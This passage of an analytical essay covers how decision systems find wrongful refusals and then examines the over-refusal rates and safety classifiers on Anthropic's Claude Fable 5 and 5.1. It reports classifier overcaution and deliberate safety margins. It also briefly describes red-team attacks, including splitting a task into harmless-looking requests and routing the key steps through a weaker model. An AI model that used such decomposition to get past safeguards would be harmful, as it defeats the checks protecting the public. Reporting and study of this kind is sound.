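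This rule doesn't prevent ossification, because a good group whose first few borrowers default through bad luck may never get another chance. The rule can still be the most profitable policy, because further tests would cost more than the discounted profits they were likely to bring. Wei also shows that a lender that valued distant profits as highly as present ones should always keep some chance of acceptance, which agrees with Kilbertus and colleagues. The proof doesn't determine how large that chance should be.

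Both approaches give a refusal a value of zero, because the lender can't observe what the refused applicant lost. If they included that loss, more tests would be worth their cost.

### Appeals, audits and expiry dates

There are cheaper ways to look for wrongful refusals, especially where someone can examine the case again.

| Method | Wrongful refusals it can detect | Wrongful acceptances it can detect |
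|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Refused cases that turn out well when accepted | Only what ordinary acceptances already reveal |
| Appeals | Those that someone contests | Few, unless people can also contest acceptances |
| Random audit of refused cases | A share of all kinds, as judged by a second reviewer | None |
| Random audit of untouched cases | None | A share of all kinds, as judged by a second reviewer |
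| Expert re-review | Misread facts and misapplied rules | The same, if experts also see accepted cases |
| Expiry dates | Outdated refusals, once someone decides again | Outdated approvals, if those expire too |

Suppose a platform removes 500 of 10,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Of the 9,500 it leaves up, 190 break its rules. Appeals would reveal only some of the wrongful removals, because some people won't notice that their post is gone and others will think appealing is pointless.

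A random audit can estimate both kinds of mistake. A second reviewer, who doesn't know the first decision, might judge 100 random removals and 100 random posts that were left up. On average she would find 20 wrongful removals and 2 posts that should have come down. Scaled up to all the posts, that gives 100 wrongful removals and 190 wrongful acceptances. A platform that audited only its removals would miss the wrongful acceptances, which are more common. The estimates are rough, because a sample of 100 removals could easily give an error rate from 12 to 28 per cent, and the other estimate rests on about two posts. The audit also corrects only the few posts it samples.

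Experts can correct more mistakes per hour if they focus on doubtful cases, such as those close to the threshold. But these cases aren't a random sample, so the results don't give an overall error rate. Experts may also share the original decision maker's bias, which ruined the combined labels in the simulated emergency room. In lending, a review can find misread incomes and misapplied rules, but it can't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

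Expiry dates are meant for refusals that were once correct. A platform could stop using removals as training labels after two years unless a moderator confirms them. Old removals of posts about the newly licensed medicine would then drop out even if nobody searched for them. But many correct labels would expire too, and moderators would have to confirm them again. An expiry date also achieves little if the same model then processes the same facts and produces the same answer.

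### Objections to accepting people at random

Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unacceptable or unethical to fully randomise decisions, which in a bail court would mean releasing defendants by a coin flip. They say that even limited randomisation in criminal justice needs a broader ethical debate.

One objection to lotteries is that they treat identical people differently by chance. Courts already do this when a defendant's release depends on which judge is on duty. That doesn't justify adding more chance, but researchers can often learn from the existing differences between judges without creating new ones. A lottery at least gives applicants of the same type the same chance, whereas Wei's rule, which avoids lotteries, holds early applicants to a more lenient standard than identical people who apply later. Wei calls this "sequence unfairness".

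A second objection is that these tests can harm people. A borrower who defaults on a test loan may end up with debts and a damaged credit record, though the lender can reduce this harm by keeping test loans small, explaining the test, and not pursuing borrowers who can't pay. If a defendant released as a test attacks someone, the victim never agreed to take part, and the court had no way to compensate them in advance.

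Refusal also harms people who would have repaid their loans or come back for trial. If no one tests refusals, that harm continues and goes unrecorded. The case for random acceptance is therefore fairly strong for small loans, where the applicant wants the loan and the lender can absorb most of the loss. The case is weak for defendants who might be violent, and comparing judges is a better source of evidence there.

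### When one mistake could be catastrophic

The break-even rate is the loss from a bad acceptance divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a good one. For the loans it is 300 / 400, or 75 per cent. If the harm from a bad acceptance would be a million times the benefit of a good one, the chance that a case is harmless has to exceed 99.9999 per cent for accepting it to be worthwhile.

Random tests would also teach very little. Suppose one request in 100,000 to a chatbot would help someone cause a disaster. Granting 1,000 requests at random would carry about a 1 per cent chance of including such a request. There is about a 99 per cent chance that the test would include none, and that result would also be likely if the danger were ten times greater or didn't exist.

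A developer in this position can look for wrongful refusals without granting the risky requests. It can have experts reread the requests, pass them to a less capable model, or open access only to people it has vetted. Anthropic has done all three with Claude Fable 5.

### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with separate classifiers that screen requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request went to a "fallback", the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the filters would catch some harmless requests and said fallbacks occurred in under 5 per cent of sessions. It said most biology and chemistry requests would fall back "for the time being" and gave no date for a review. Nobody can audit refused requests without a record of them, and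 Anthropic also began keeping these models' traffic for 30 days, partly to help it identify false positives.

Refusal rates in some subjects were much higher than the 5 per cent average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found refusal rates of nearly 100 per cent on biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 56 per cent when Vals AI counted them as failures.

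Anthropic at first ran another safeguard, which limited help with developing advanced AI models, without telling users. After complaints, it apologised and made the safeguard visible. Anthropic explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, whereas it could target hidden ones more narrowly, with very few false positives. It also warned in Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Making a safeguard visible can therefore cause some extra wrong refusals, but users can't contest a refusal they don't know about, and outside testers can't count it.

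On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks their technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Access returned on 1 July.

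According to the same page, many of the false positives were deliberate. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. These refusals differ from a lender's undiscovered mistakes because Anthropic expected them and judged them an acceptable tradeoff. It lacked a filter precise enough to separate the harmless requests from the dangerous ones.

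### The August revision

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology filter for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the rules for what the filter should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They retrained the filter on new data produced from those rules. This is closer to expert re-review than to exploration, since nobody had to answer dangerous requests to see what would happen.

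Anthropic reports that the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its own testing. Users should see far fewer fallbacks on everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that Opus 5 answers biology questions without a fallback because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field.

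Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next model in September, applies the 85 per cent figure more narrowly, to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose the old filter had caused 1,000 biology fallbacks, 800 on elementary questions and 200 on research. Cutting all of them by 85 per cent would leave 150. Cutting only the elementary ones by 85 per cent would leave 320 (120 elementary and 200 research), a total reduction of 68 per cent.

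On either reading, the 85 per cent figure measures how much less often the filter fires, not its error rate. A filter could fire less often because it is more accurate or merely because it is more lenient. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests and research that could be used for harm. That check matters as much as the 85 per cent figure, but Anthropic describes it in more general terms.

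### False positives in Fable 5.1

According to Anthropic's system card of 1 September, Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards, so it brought no further improvement there. Its cybersecurity filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking.

To measure false positives, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A language model then picked out the sessions that were purely defensive, such as fixing a known flaw. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's had, though more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. An advantage of using other models' traffic is that it can include the kinds of request that users had stopped sending to Fable. But if the language model that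 picked the sessions misjudged the same requests as the filter, those wrongful refusals would not be counted.

The launch announcement reports a 60 per cent improvement, described in one place as fewer false positives and in another as fewer interventions per coding session. Part of the improvement comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. Blocking that work was correct under the old policy, so allowing it reduces interventions without correcting any filter errors.

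Anthropic looked for wrongful acceptances by paying outsiders to attack the filters in test environments. One company, Trajectory Labs, sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours. It found working attacks in four sessions, each time by splitting the task into requests that looked harmless and using a weaker model for the crucial steps. A reviewer who checked the requests to Fable 5.1 one at a time could have approved all of them.

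Professional biology research remains blocked on Fable 5.1. Anthropic has begun giving vetted scientists access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser filters, through a programme developed with the US government. Their work may show which blocked requests are useful and how scientists use the answers. But Anthropic chose these users because it trusts them, so even a perfect safety record would not show that the same requests are safe to grant to anonymous users.
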